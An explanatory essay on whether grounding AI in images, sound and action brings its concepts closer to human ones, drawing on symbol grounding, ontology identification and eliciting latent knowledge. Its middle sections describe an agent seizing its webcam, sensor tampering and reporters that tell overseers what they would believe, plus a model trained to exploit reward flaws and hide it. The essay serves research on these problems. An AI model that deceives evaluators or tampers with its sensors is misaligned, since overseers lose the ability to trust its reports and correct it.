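# Does grounding AI in images, sound and action bring its concepts closer to human ones?

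## What grounding is, and which gap it might narrow

Grounding means connecting words to what they are about through perception or action, not only through other words. A child who learns "dog" while looking at a dog has a grounded word. A program trained only on text, where "dog" appears near "leash" and "vet", does not, at least not directly. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about this difference long before language models existed. It matters for AI safety because people want AI systems to avoid harm, respect persons and seek consent, and whether a system follows those instructions as intended depends on the concepts it attaches to the words. Those concepts need to match ours, or we need a reliable way to translate between the two. Many large models now learn from images and sound as well as text, and some learn from the movements of robots. Whether this makes the matching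 or the translation easier is an open question.

A concept, such as "chair" or "consent", is whatever lets a person or a model group cases together and draw inferences about them. This definition doesn't require consciousness. A representation is the pattern of internal numbers a model produces for an input. Researchers treat it as a point in a space so they can measure whether "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "invoice". A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, video, sound or action.

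Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to check, before each procedure, that the patient has consented. At first the assistant gets only a written note that the doctor explained the risks and the patient agreed and signed the form. Later the hospital also gives it video of the conversation, with sound. In the video, the doctor covers the risks in forty seconds. The patient looks at her son, who nods. She waits, says "I suppose so", and signs. The note was accurate, but it left out most of what a nurse in the room would have used to judge whether she had consented.

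If the assistant wrongly clears this patient, there are three possible explanations. First, it may lack the distinction between agreeing and merely going along, in which case both produce the same internal state and no question will reveal a difference. Second, it may have the distinction but organise it differently from people. For example, it may treat a signature as central to consent, so that a sedated patient who signed is a clear case and a lucid patient who only nodded is a doubtful one. Most people would judge these cases the other way round. Such a model does well on ordinary cases but badly on unusual ones. Third, it may have the distinction and organise it much as people do, but not use it. When asked whether the patient consented, it answers "doubtful", but when asked to fill tomorrow's operating list, it includes her.

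Video could plausibly supply a distinction the model lacks, since the hesitation is in the footage but not in the note. It might also change how the model arranges cases, if people arrange them partly by what they see and hear. It is much harder to see why video alone would make a model act on a distinction it already has. Each of these changes also needs different evidence. A distinction can be shown to exist by reading it off the model's internal states, although finding the counterpart of a human concept inside a learned model is a hard problem, known as ontology identification. Showing that the arrangement is human-like requires comparing the model with people. Showing that the model uses a distinction requires evidence of a causal link between the representation and the system's behaviour. Without that evidence, Pavlick (2023) observes in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*,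 a critic can dismiss the representation as a by-product.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The classic statement of the worry is *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990). He was writing about symbolic AI, programs that manipulate tokens by explicit rules that refer only to the tokens' shapes. He asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to more entries, never to the things the words refer to. He added in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary. The footnote now bears on language models, which companies built in roughly this way, by training them on most of what people have written.

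Harnad's remedy used two kinds of representation. Iconic representations are analogue copies of sensory input, and they let a creature tell one horse from another. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from things one might confuse with them, such as mules. Once those categories have names, the names can be used to define other words, so not every word needs its own contact with the world. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, then "zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, inherits their grounding, and somebody who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. In the same way, "consent", which has no shape or colour, might inherit grounding from words for asking, nodding and pulling away.

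Harnad expected neural networks to find the features. Language models are neural networks, but the ones that learn from text alone have no sensory projections to find features in. In *Language writ large*, a published dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2025) admits he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but still denies that it understands, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding.

The best-known version of the argument as applied to language models is by the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. It defines understanding as recovering i from e. A model trained only on text gets only the expressions, and however many it gets, they give it no information about the intents.

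They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, she writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has some sticks, and asks what she should do.

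The octopus argument contains two claims. The first is a prediction that the octopus will eventually give itself away, which later results have weakened. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Three years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that current models often gave plausible answers to questions like the catapult one. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) adds that language models have also learned integer addition, which Bender and Koller had ruled out. The second claim is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however well it writes about coconuts, so improvements in models' text do not count against it.

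Bender and Koller also describe a less famous thought experiment that bears more directly on multimodal models. A model trains on English text and a large set of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Then someone shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller expect the model to fail, because photographs alone don't show it how words relate to pictures. They accept that a model could learn meaning from text joined to other data, but only to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. By that standard, a recording of the whole consent conversation would be much more useful for learning meaning than a stock photo captioned "patient signing form".

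### Meaning as a place among other concepts

The main reply is that reference was never central to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. Everyone can picture one, but a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an online record, and we would still call it a stamp. Stamps share a role, since people pay for them and put them on letters so that somebody will deliver the letters. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's relations to other concepts make it what it is. In physics, f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and people reason with it perfectly well while having only a hazy idea of what mass ultimately is.

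According to Piantadosi and Hill, text can reveal those relations because human conceptual roles generated it. Astronomers could infer gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and a learner might infer the concepts behind sentences in the same way.

Pavlick describes some direct evidence for this. Her group gave language models a few colour words with their numerical colour codes and asked them to name the rest. After seeing the primary and secondary colours plus 54 shades of pink and red, the largest models could name distant colours such as navy, with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. The models seem to have already learned how colours relate to one another, and to have used the examples to match those relations to the codes. Pavlick also responds to those who argue that meaning requires reference. Her readers have never met her grandmother, but after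 reading the name "Jean Pavlick" they can refer to her, because they got the name from someone who knew her. Most of us refer to most things in this way, and she sees no reason why a model that reads what people wrote could not do the same.

The relational view has a weakness. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that it is trivial to find some mapping between two sets of things, so a matching pattern cannot by itself make an internal state *about* colour. They say the state must also carry information about the thing it represents, possibly by a long chain through human writers, and have a history that gave it the function of carrying that information. They argue that training that rewards a chatbot for true answers can provide such a history. If they are right, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, since a text-only model may have it and a model that takes in pixels may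 represent only patterns of pixels. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding at issue but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

The outcome of this debate matters little for the hospital. Consent seems more like a stamp than a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill note that a treaty remains valid if someone destroys the paper, and similarly, a signed form is only evidence of consent. So a model may well be able to learn much of the concept from text. But Piantadosi and Hill also cite studies in which models trained on several modalities matched human judgements better than text-only models did, and they expect that agency and surroundings like ours may give machines the most human-like understanding of language.

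### A bat's concepts are grounded too

A concept can be grounded without being like a human one. A bat finds moths by echo and catches them in the air, so whatever lets it tell prey from leaves is thoroughly grounded in perception and action. But its categories presumably depend on echoes and wingbeats, not on a moth's colour, so nobody would expect them to match ours.

Research on people suggests the same. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) reviews the research programme in psychology that explains concepts by the reactivation of sensory, motor and other experience. It lists three influences on grounding: the situation, the individual's body (such as being left-handed) and regularities of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity. If this is correct, perception should bring a learner's concepts closer to human ones only to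 the extent that its senses, body and circumstances resemble ours. Concepts can also be similar without the relevant perception. Pavlick cites work on children born blind, whose language develops largely as sighted children's does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of those recordings. They use this thought experiment to show that even the richest sensory data do not guarantee reference. But such a model might well end up with very human concepts, because the recordings came from human bodies. They judge that captioned images from the web, like text, carry far less information than such recordings about the world and about what people do in it. In a later blog post, they raise the possibility that models have contents that are partly or wholly "alien", because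 the pressures that shaped the models were alien too. A model could therefore become less like us even as it became better grounded.

### Three ways of building a multimodal model

How much perception can shape a model's concepts depends on how engineers build the model. One common method starts with a finished language model and attaches a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. A connector then learns to map those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. Pavlick reports an extreme case in which the connector was a single linear map and the language model had learned from text alone. The combined model's captions were surprisingly detailed when the vision encoder had learned with language. They were roughly right when the encoder had learned only to reconstruct images, without text, though a tennis racket might be described as a baseball bat. In a design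 like this, the concepts come mostly from text, and the connector translates the picture into them. Such an assistant could watch the consent video and still judge it by a concept of consent it learned from text.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures. Training moves the representation of each picture closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Words and images therefore shape each other's representations, but only in ways that help tell one caption from another, and few captions mention that somebody hesitated. CLIP does not write answers itself, but developers often use its image encoder as the vision encoder in the attached design.

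The remaining option is to train one network on every kind of data from the start. Gato, an early example that Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, learned from text, images, robot joint torques and button presses. As in CLIP, perception can influence a concept while it is first forming, but here this happens inside the network that also writes the answers. One has to measure how much influence perception has, and can't infer it from the label "multimodal", which covers all three designs.

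### Why clean tests are hard to run

The ideal experiment would take two models of the same size, trained the same way on the same text, and give images to only one of them. No such pair exists at the frontier, because developers routinely train their leading models on images and don't release text-only versions. The term "LLM" has broadened too. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for systems that process images and tool commands as well as language, and flags the narrower meaning where it matters.

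The obvious substitutes are all flawed. Comparing a new multimodal model with an older text-only one mixes the effect of images with the effects of size, data and fine-tuning. Withholding images from a multimodal model at test time doesn't undo what it learned from them in training. Captions are also a problem because they add text, and unusually visual text, to the training data, so a fair control has to train on the same captions without the images. Even a model that has apparently learned from images alone may have had help from language. As Pavlick notes, an encoder trained to sort photographs into named categories learns human categories from those labels.

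Researchers therefore train their own matched pairs of small models, in which they can hold nearly everything except grounding fixed. These comparisons show clearly what grounding does in small models, but they are less informative about a concept like consent, which a small model may hardly have with or without grounding. A difference between two small models could also shrink or grow in models a thousand times larger.

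## The problem of finding a human concept inside a learned model

Even if video gave a model a better concept of consent than text alone could, developers would still have to find that concept among the model's internal numbers before they could use it to state a goal or check an answer. This is the problem of ontology identification. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. Much of the early work on the problem studied imaginary agents simple enough to reason about exactly.

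### The diamond maximiser

The standard example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote. He asks how to program an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky also assumes the agent has unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty isn't about efficiency.

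He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be producing its sensory input and favours those that have predicted it well. One of these programs might contain a model of the world accurate to the atom. But the programmers can interpret only the program's output, its prediction of what the webcam will send next. They have no general rule for counting the diamonds represented inside an arbitrary program. If they told the agent to maximise pictures of diamonds instead, it could take over the webcam and feed itself pictures.

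Yudkowsky therefore imagines a variant called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses its programmers can read. The programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and the agent considers only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Each atom is an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers can write a function that counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others, and it works on every hypothesis the agent can consider.

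Then the agent sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, but none of its hypotheses includes atomic nuclei. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. Under this hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are data in the computer and contain no type-6 objects, so the hand-written definition still runs without error but no longer matches anything the programmers wanted. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do.

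A person in the same position would simply conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and knew of no candidate formula for it.

Training examples don't avoid the problem. The programmers could label pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever caused them, but a picture has many causes, including the stone, the light and the camera. Old labels also can't settle cases that only the new physics distinguishes. For example, carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. People who had never heard of neutrons could not have intended their labels to include or exclude a diamond made of carbon-14.

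Yudkowsky sees the same difficulty in the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. An AI that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle this moral question while making what looked like a technical update. It could ask its programmers, but only if it could still identify them in its new model.

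A commenter on the article objects that the problem is an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argues that nobody seriously proposes to write human values into a fixed ontology by hand, and that a system that had learned what "programmer" means from perception could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. Modern systems do learn nearly all their concepts, but they still face a version of the problem because several different concepts can fit the same labels. The problem can also arise before any new physics is discovered. Yudkowsky expects an agent to find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks.

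### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a procedure for carrying a very simple agent's goal over to a new model. The old model, O₀, has a finite number of hidden states, and the agent's goal is a utility function U that assigns a number to each state. The agent then adopts a more accurate model, O₁, with a different set of states. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map can be uncertain and divide one new state between several old ones. The agent values a new state by averaging the utilities of the old states it maps to.

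To find a good map, de Blanc also looks for a second map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He then requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities with which action x moves the agent from one state to another, and let A be the table of what it senses in each state. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, takes the action there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts:

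φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ, and in the other direction φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ.

The sensations should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. A program starts from random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table below shows the best map from ten runs. The last column applies the same map to the goal of standing in the second cell from the left, which de Blanc did not consider.

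| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over intact, partly because the agent can sense the right end in both models. The other goal becomes ambiguous. In the old corridor, the second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, those descriptions pick out different cells, and the structure of the models doesn't determine which one the programmer meant.

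The map is also inaccurate in the middle. Moving right from new cell 3 always takes the agent to cell 4, but multiplying the matrices gives a translated prediction of only 36% for cell 4 and about 50% for cell 5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and he leaves the case of replaced sensors to others. Adding a camera or a microphone to an assistant changes its sensors, so the method as it stands could not transfer a goal from a text-only model to a multimodal one. It would also need both models written out as tables of states, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

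### When the human's model is the faulty one

De Blanc's agent replaces a worse model with a better one. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, points out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the goal may come from a human whose own model was wrong. People mostly value things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call these inferred things latent variables. People also want them to be real, not just to look real. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts for an AI to make happy. The AI will predict badly if it adopts this person's model, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

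Most human concepts, unlike "ghost", match something in the world. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree tells you about others. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about whether many different learners would settle on the same patterns. Consent may be somewhere in between. If people imagine that a patient has a settled wish before anyone asks her, but her wish actually forms during the conversation, a very accurate model might contain nothing that matches what they imagined.

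Pictures and video don't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone snapshots of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world with a genocide in an obscure country as highly as a peaceful one, because the snapshots don't show the genocide. They give a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear in news pictures. The AI could conclude that people object to genocide mainly when it is in the news.

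Judging what people want by what they do can mislead in a similar way. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from behaviour. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

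Rane and colleagues give a limit on how much an observer can lose by making this assumption. Let D be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the true probabilities of the outcomes and those the person has in mind. Let R be the size of the largest reward, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, set how much later rewards count. The observer uses the inferred goals to plan in the real task. The gap in value between plans learned with and without attention to the person's concepts is then at most

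γ · R · D / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 90 times D. The total discounted reward must then lie between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20. A D of just 0.1 allows a gap of 9. Alice is completely wrong about the door, so D is 2 and the limit is 180, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 20 anyway. The formula thus shows that small differences in concepts can permit large errors about values, but it doesn't show that the errors happen.

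Rane and colleagues used simulations for that, on three small grids where coloured squares stood for the bakery and the restaurant, and light-blue notches in dark-blue blocks stood for the unlocked buildings. One algorithm inferred only which goal the walker preferred, while the other also inferred whether the walker understood the notches. The two algorithms did about equally well when the walker understood the notches. In the hard case, the walker preferred the pink goal but didn't understand notches and could reach that goal on only one of the three grids. The algorithm that ignored the walker's concepts confidently inferred the wrong preference, and the other inferred the right one.

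A hundred people then watched the same routes. In the hard case 70% of them identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. Rane and colleagues conclude that people take account of each other's concepts when they infer goals. Participants had read in the instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it, which probably helped. People's answers also correlated more strongly with the algorithm that modelled concepts (0.97 against 0.76), but each correlation is based on only four cases.

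The same problem can arise in a hospital, where a patient may sign a consent form for an operation because she wrongly believes that the doctor will stop treating her if she refuses. A system that assumes she knows her options would infer that she wants the operation. Video might help if her face or her questions revealed the false belief, but the system would still have to consider that she might be mistaken.

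### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the non-profit Alignment Research Center restated the problem for systems that learn everything from data. They imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

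Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. The predicted footage would look fine. But the predictor could hardly have got the footage right without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting it to report facts of this kind. (An honest report wouldn't ensure that the system acted on it, which is a separate question.)

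The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't check its answers in complicated cases, so they train it on simple cases where they are confident of the right answer.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables joined by arrows that show what depends on what. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The desired reporter is a *direct translator*, which finds the points where the predictor's model places diamond and converts them into a value of the people's variable. But training could instead produce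 a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Training can't select the direct translator over the human simulator. The labels are what people concluded from the footage, which is by definition what the simulator answers, so it fits them perfectly. The direct translator fits them equally well where people are right but worse where they are wrong, so mistaken labels favour the simulator.

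Christiano and colleagues then consider penalties that might make training favour the translator over the human simulator. A penalty on complexity should do this at first, because the simulator has to model how people reason, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours. But that mapping gets more complex as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Eventually the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe even one plausible way it could fail, because they want methods that keep working however capable AI systems become. This standard is much stricter than requiring a strategy to work most of the time, so a strategy that fails it could still be useful.

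### What more cameras and microphones would change

Suppose the owners of the vault add a microphone. The table below shows how each reporter would answer "Is the diamond there?" in three invented cases.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator, camera only | Human simulator, camera and microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber drills noisily behind a painted screen and takes the diamond | No | Yes | No |
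| A robber replaces both picture and sound with old recordings and takes the diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The microphone makes the vault safer because people now hear the drill and label the second case correctly. But the simulator predicts what people would conclude from everything they see and hear, so its answer changes with theirs and now agrees with the translator's in that case. The two still disagree in the third case, where people's labels would match the simulator's answer. In no case do the labels fit the translator better than the simulator. A hundred more sensors would add cases like the second, but they wouldn't change this pattern unless nobody could fool them all.

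A cleverer idea is to let the people who write the labels listen to the microphone without ever training the predictor to forecast it. Training on those labels then penalizes a simulator that considers only the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that training might instead produce a better simulator, which infers what the hidden sensors would record and reports what a person would conclude from all of them. The paper claims only that this is possible and doesn't estimate how likely it is, so hidden sensors may well help in practice.

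Researchers who build tests for this problem reason the same way. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) leaves tampering out of the examples with trusted labels, partly because a detection method should still work when the extra measurement used to produce those labels can itself be fooled.

Extra modalities might also help without any new labels. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* notes that several cameras show consistent views of the diamond from different angles, an intricate pattern that needs an explanation. Normally the explanation is that one diamond causes all the pictures. If researchers could find the part of the predictor responsible for this agreement in ordinary cases, they could raise an alarm whenever the same agreement arose in some other way. Sound that matched the video would give them more agreement to explain.

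But this only works if the predictor's computation differs between the two situations, and it may not. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares such a predictor to the Fermat test for prime numbers. Every prime passes the test, but so do rare composites called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), and nothing in the test distinguishes them from primes. Likewise, a predictor's computation might not distinguish real smiles from interference with the sensors.

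A direct translator reports what the predictor has learned about the world, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe. If training on images and sound brought the predictor's concepts closer to ours, the direct translator would be simpler, so a penalty on complexity would select it more often. How much this would help is uncertain, because the same training might also simplify the human simulator. A model trained on thousands of hours of video of people reacting to what they see has learned a lot about what people will believe when they see something.

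A new modality could even widen the gap, because the data from many sensors, unlike photographs and speech, doesn't resemble what humans perceive. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes a drone that streams data to a human operator from its camera and its LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The operator receives the same data as the drone but can't interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone may have much better estimates of the shape and distance of nearby objects.

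In the hospital, no reporter could extract the patient's hesitation from a model that had only the written note, but a model with the recordings might represent it. If nurses watched the recordings and labelled each one "consented" or "did not consent", though, the assistant could learn to predict what a nurse would conclude. That would usually be the right answer, but it would be wrong for a patient whose family had pressured her beforehand and who hid it well.

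### Attempts to solve it in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it was hard. By 2026, formal work had done more to explain the difficulty than to solve the problem.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, whether or not it is true. They prove two theorems about agents that learn from feedback. Under the first, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions will simulate the evaluator. Under the second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the training method does not favour some equally capable agents over others. The second theorem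 might not apply to a method that examines an agent's internal workings or favours simpler agents.

To set ontology identification aside, they assume in their proofs that the agent and its developers model the world with the same variables. They admit that it is unclear what would count as an honest answer when a question refers to something missing from the agent's model. But the assumption makes the theorems more relevant to grounding. Images and sound could at most give a model exactly our concepts, and the agent in these theorems already has them but can still learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept.

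*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the training data by marking most text as something somebody said and reserving plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. A hospital record would then become "the doctor wrote that the patient agreed". The model would have to estimate whether she did agree, and users could ask about that instead of what people would say. The paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is "not fully resolved", because a model could hold information in a form that it can't put into words.

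*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps human feedback but varies the quality of the oversight during training and makes the model's answers depend on that quality. In deployment, users can then ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Training included no such evaluator, so the quality of that answer depends on how well the model extrapolates.

Other methods try to get the information out of a finished model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds an "honest persona" that a special string of text switches on. The test used a model that Anthropic, the AI company, had trained to exploit fictional flaws in a reward system and to hide that it was doing so. The persona detected the problem with 96% accuracy. An outside observer couldn't have recognised these flaws from the conversations, so much of the accuracy probably reflects the model's own information. Some of it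 probably comes from shortcuts the persona picked up from its training data, which another model generated.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic for describing a language model's internal states in words. One copy of the model learns to describe a state, and another learns to rebuild the state from the description alone. Both are rewarded for how closely the rebuilt state matches the original, and the trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variance. The descriptions have some connection to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the state and used the difference to steer the model. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

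The descriptions also contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can check such details against the text. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so for those they look for indirect support, such as whether signs that the model suspects it is being tested become rarer when the scenario is more realistic.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), an earlier study of similar tools, reports evidence that the describing model may draw on its own knowledge instead of the internal state it is supposed to describe. It would then resemble the human simulator, giving a plausible account without translating the state. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tries to address this with feedback that rewards a description for information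 that rebuilding a single state would miss.

All these methods describe a model's state in ordinary human words, which may not match the model's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that humans and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and that even those they seem to share, such as positive or negative sentiment, would differ on close inspection. The paper proposes new words for the machine's concepts. For example, if the hospital's assistant grouped together everyone who had signed and not objected, its developers could give that group its own name instead of calling it "consent".

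## Why models trained on different inputs might reach the same concepts

Several lines of theory predict that a model's concepts will mostly match ours. On this view, the structure of the world makes some concepts far more useful than others, so capable learners will discover the same ones whether they learn from text, photographs or sound. If that is right, translating between a model's concepts and ours should be fairly easy, and few of the model's concepts would need new names. Images and sound would also matter less than one might expect, because a model with enough text would reach the same concepts without them.

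### Many tasks, large models and simple solutions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events they record correspond to the objects.

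Their first reason is that modern models have to do many things at once. A model that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on almost any difference between them, such as the shape of the ears. If it also has to predict how the animal moves, what it eats and how it looks from behind, far fewer representations will work. Predicting the next word, or a missing part of a picture, amounts to a huge number of such tasks.

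Size also affects whether networks reach the same concepts. If one representation is best for common training objectives, two small networks may be unable to express it and settle for different approximations, while two large networks can both reach it. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple solutions, and they suggest that this bias gets stronger as networks grow. This would make large networks less likely to diverge, even though they could fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways.

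This doesn't show that the common solution would be a human one. People choose the tasks that models are trained on, and the tasks a bat faces might narrow the options to a quite different solution. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit the argument to systems that perform many tasks. A program that only predicts protein structures may share little with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

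### What a contrastive learner recovers

Huh and colleagues also work out mathematically what models might converge on in a simplified world made up of a sequence of separate events. A camera, a microphone or a writer can record each event. A contrastive learner receives these records in pairs. Some pairs come from events close together in time, and others combine two records at random. The learner learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

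Suppose the two kinds are equally common. Records a and b turn up together with probability P(a,b) among the real pairs and P(a)P(b) among the random ones. The odds that the pair is real are therefore P(a,b) divided by P(a)P(b), and the logarithm of these odds is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a,b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))].

PMI is zero when a and b occur together as often as they would by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when less often. If P(a) and P(b) are both 0.1, the joint probability by chance would be 0.01. If the actual joint probability is 0.04, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39.

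The learner gives each record x a vector f(x) and uses the dot product of two vectors, a measure of their similarity, to estimate the log odds. Given enough data and a sufficiently smooth world, the best possible vectors satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a,b) + c,

where c is the same for every pair. So two things are similar in the model to the extent that they occur together more often than chance.

Suppose one learner sees only images and another sees only text. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share an image or a sentence, then two images occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences. Both learners therefore have the same PMI values to recover, so they learn the same similarities.

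The result depends on each modality preserving all the information about the events, which the hospital's written notes don't do. The video shows whether a patient signs at once or after a long pause, but the note records only "signed". In the invented figures below, a is the event that a relative answers for the patient, with probability 0.1.

| Record | Probability | Probability together with a | PMI with a |
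|---|---|---|---|
| Video: signs after a long pause | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| Video: signs at once | 0.3 | 0.01 | −1.10 |
| Note: "signed" | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A learner trained on the video would place talkative relatives close to long pauses and far from quick signatures, while one trained on the notes would find only a weak link between talkative relatives and signing. More notes of the same kind wouldn't help, because the other two numbers can't be calculated from 0.22 alone.

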